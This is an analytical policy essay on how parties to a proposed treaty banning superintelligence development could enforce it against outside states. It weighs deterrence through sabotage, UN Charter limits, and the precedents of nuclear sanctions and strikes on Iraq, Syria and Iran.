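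The trigger is much lower than this comparison suggests. Under the earlier draft, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. A country outside the treaty that repeated this training run would fall under the same presumption. Low limits make sense for deciding which projects to inspect, but exceeding them is a poor reason to bomb a project.

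### Sabotage between rivals

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to threaten similar attacks even without a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. It would sabotage the rival's project, starting with covert operations and cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centres if those failed. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They say they are not advocating attacks, and they want to make the standoff more stable through agreed warnings and inspections. To deal with small pariah states, they rely more on keeping the technology out of reach.

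MAIM would disable an AI project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubts that the threat would work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, using China as the attacker and the United States as the leader:

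- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70% likely).
- If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the standoff slows AI by six months or more. China might fear retaliation, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary research becomes intolerable. American developers might also move to hardened underground sites. The percentages are Delaney's own guesses, and using 80% at each step would raise the result to 51%.

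Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain.

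According to Barnett and Scher, this kind of standoff is stable only if each side can monitor and sabotage what the other is doing. China and the United States might be able to do this to each other. But Barbados could neither monitor nor sabotage American projects, so an American threat to sabotage a project in Barbados would simply be coercion.

### What the law allows

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it or take away that state's rights. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against any state, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

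Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept that a state may strike first to stop an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. A strike against a training run that might produce something dangerous next year would be hard to justify under that test.

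MIRI's draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter anyway. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be so fast and so destructive that self-defence may require acting early. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. The parties could accept these readings among themselves, but Article 103 puts a member's Charter duties above its duties under any other treaty. If the parties bombed an outsider, it could still call the attack illegal and claim self-defence when it hit back.

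The milder measures raise fewer legal problems. States can generally refuse to trade with each other unless a trade agreement prevents it. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* concludes that most cyber sabotage would probably fall below the legal threshold for force, though other rules would still restrict it. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, a use of force, but no government has formally called it one.

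The Security Council could bind states without their consent, as it did with Resolution 1540. It could order sanctions on an AI project or authorise an attack on it, with at least nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Even if the United States and China led the treaty, any of the other three could block a resolution. Russia could veto any measure against itself, so the Council could lawfully coerce only states without a veto, such as Peru.

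### What sanctions achieved

North Korea shows the limits of sanctions. The Security Council first imposed them over the country's nuclear weapons in October 2006, days after its first test. North Korea carried out five more tests over the next 11 years and now has around 50 warheads. In 2016 and 2017 the Council banned most of its main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped its oil imports. Its recorded exports fell by about 90% in two years. At a summit in Hanoi in 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to close his main nuclear complex if the United States lifted most of these sanctions, but the talks failed and North Korea kept its weapons.

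Enforcement weakened in 2024, when Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that investigated violations. The panel had suspected North Korea of stealing about $3 billion in cryptocurrency between 2017 and 2023. At the prices given earlier, that would buy about 85,000 AI chips, if North Korea could find a seller.

Sanctions worked better on Iran, which wanted to sell oil and use foreign banks. In 2015 it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the 90% that a bomb needs, and the Council lifted most of its sanctions in return. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. A government will make concessions to end sanctions only if it expects the relief to last.

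### What strikes achieved

Three countries have had nuclear sites destroyed or badly damaged in attacks meant to keep them from getting a bomb.

| Country and year | Target | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | An unfinished French-built reactor | A larger secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | A secret reactor that was almost complete | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, 2025 | Enrichment and other nuclear sites | Inspectors lost access, and a bigger war began in 2026 |

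Israel carried out the first two attacks alone. After the attack on Iraq, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel, and Saddam Hussein's nuclear programme grew from about 400 people to about 7,000. The programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors. Syria did not retaliate for the 2007 attack, perhaps because Israel stayed silent, which let Syria avoid admitting any loss.

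Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The bombing destroyed equipment, but the outside world also lost most of its knowledge of the programme as a result. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no work since the bombing to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). However, inspectors have not been able to enter the bombed sites and cannot say what has happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

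The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* puts the death toll of the war that followed at 8,000 or more.

The hardware damage from a strike on an AI project could last longer than the damage from a strike on Iran's nuclear program, because Iran makes its own centrifuges, whereas almost no country can make advanced chips. If suppliers refused to sell to the host country, it could not replace the chips it had lost. But copies of the model and the training methods could survive on a few disks in another country.

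### Why treaty members were the ones struck

Iraq, Syria and Iran all belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when their nuclear sites were attacked. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and nobody has bombed their nuclear sites to stop them from building weapons.

The contrast is real, but a recent attack qualifies it. In March 2026 Iranian missiles hit Dimona and Arad, the largest towns near Israel's main nuclear research centre (Fortune, 2026), more than half a century after Israel acquired nuclear weapons. Iran described the attack on Dimona as retaliation for a strike on its own Natanz site, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and the IAEA had no indication that the research centre was damaged.

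Joining the treaty does not seem to have caused the attacks. Israel would hardly have left a secret Syrian reactor alone if Syria had never ratified. All three targets lacked nuclear weapons and had no ally willing to fight for them. Pakistan built its bomb in the 1980s, when the United States needed its help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. North Korea was still a member in 1994, when the Clinton administration considered bombing its main reactor complex. Like the powerful outsiders, it was spared, largely because its artillery could have killed huge numbers of people in Seoul.

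A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's national security committee argued that membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had brought Iran no benefit and had not protected it from attack, according to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. An AI treaty could create the same resentment if its members were attacked while stronger outsiders were not.

### Weak hosts and strong holdouts

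Tuvalu would be cheap for a developer to persuade, but it would also be one of the easiest countries to stop. The parties could threaten its fishing income or its access to dollars, or turn back the ship carrying the chips. The developer could respond with more money but not with naval protection. Nauru gave up its shell banks under financial pressure alone, and a government that wanted only the fee would probably give up an AI project too.

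A nuclear-armed holdout would be expensive to buy off and dangerous to attack. Pakistan, for example, would want far more than a few million dollars to give up a technology it thought it needed against India, and bombing Pakistan could start a nuclear war.

Force is therefore easiest to use against hosts that the chip suppliers could mostly stop anyway, and hardest against countries with their own chips and strong armies. It would be most useful against countries between these extremes. Malaysia, for example, already has many advanced chips but no nuclear weapons and no ally bound to fight for it. If it let a developer use those chips for a banned training run, refusing to sell it more would come too late. But Malaysia trades so much that the threat of sanctions might be enough without force.

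### When a small host has a powerful protector

A weak host becomes much harder to coerce if a great power protects it. In 1962 Cuba let the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on its territory. President Kennedy considered bombing the sites but chose a naval blockade, because an air strike might have led to war with Moscow. He then settled the matter with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and neither consulted Fidel Castro, who was furious. Khrushchev removed the missiles, and in return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

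In a more recent case, American protection did not deter an attack on data centres in the Gulf. Iran struck Amazon data centres there in March 2026, while it was at war with the United States. Some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages, and Amazon advised customers to move critical work elsewhere, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Attacks on America's Gulf partners have continued. In November, JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported that Bahrain and Kuwait were intercepting drones and other aerial attacks, and that the United States had bombed an Iranian missile site.

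These attacks show that data centres are easy to hit, but they are weaker evidence about enforcing a treaty, because Iran was already fighting the protector. A coalition at peace would have to decide whether stopping one project was worth starting such a war.

How parties can enforce a treaty against a state outside it depends largely on whether that state's protector has joined. If the United States were a party and the United Arab Emirates were not, Washington could withhold chips and military support, and bombing would probably be unnecessary. If Russia stayed outside and protected a project in Belarus, the parties would in effect be confronting Russia and might have to bargain with Moscow, as Kennedy did during the Cuban missile crisis. A treaty that included every nuclear-armed power would leave small host states with few possible protectors.

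### Mistakes about what a data centre is doing

A developer can use the same chips to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that rivals cannot see an AI project's activities well enough to base threats on them.

Suppose there are 1,000 large data centres outside the treaty, and one of them is training a forbidden model. Suppose also that intelligence services detect forbidden training 95% of the time and wrongly accuse a harmless data centre 1% of the time. They would raise about 11 alarms, about ten of them false. If they checked each suspect again with an equally accurate, independent method, an alarm confirmed by the second check would be right about 90% of the time.

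However, independent evidence is hard to get. American and British intelligence used unreliable information about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. MIRI's draft would let the council ask a state outside the treaty for information, and an innocent state could clear itself by inviting inspectors in. But the invasion of Iraq went ahead even though inspectors had been there in the preceding months and had found no banned weapons programme.

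Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information is dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan, and that inspections would improve it. This is a good argument for inspections, but it does not make it safe to attack a state that has not been inspected.

### The risk of a larger war

In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that saving humanity would justify limited military action to enforce a treaty, and even a full war if the other side chose to escalate. They expect clear warnings from several great powers to make force unnecessary in most cases.

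Whether an attack is worthwhile depends heavily on how dangerous the project is. Suppose that bombing a nuclear-armed state carries a 10% risk of a war that kills a billion people, and has a 50% chance of stopping the project permanently. The expected death toll from war is 100 million. Counting only people alive today, the attack would be worthwhile if the project had more than a 2.5% chance of killing all eight billion. If the chance of stopping the project were only 10%, that threshold would rise to 12.5%.

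Many researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, but their estimates cover all future AI. The threshold here applies to a single project, which might never come close to superintelligence.

The same reasoning would set a very low threshold for war against a weak state. If a war killed 8,000 people and had an even chance of stopping the project, the threshold would be one in 500,000. Nobody can estimate the danger of a foreign data centre that precisely, so a government that reasoned this way could justify a war on very little evidence.

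### Attacks on rivals under cover of the treaty

A government might also use AI as an excuse to cripple a competitor. The stated aim of the 2026 attack on Iran was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but the attack went far beyond nuclear sites. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* stresses that the attack killed Iran's supreme leader and came two days after both sides had agreed to continue nuclear talks.

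MIRI's draft forbids attacks meant to change a government. Scher and colleagues argue that powerful states would act against a project they feared whether or not a treaty mentioned such action, so the treaty should say when they may act and when they must stop. These limits are weakest against the United States and China, because either could block the later draft's council from finding its own attack unjustified.

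### Unequal treatment

Enforcement would be much less equal than the limits on training. Many countries could punish Peru for breaking the limits, but if the United States broke them, only another nuclear power could credibly threaten its data centres. The two would then be back in the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

The defenders' best reply is that a successful treaty would protect Peruvians from American and Chinese superintelligence, as well as Americans from a project in Peru. That gives Peru a reason to want the ban, but it does not justify denying Peru a vote on when other countries may bomb a data centre in Lima.
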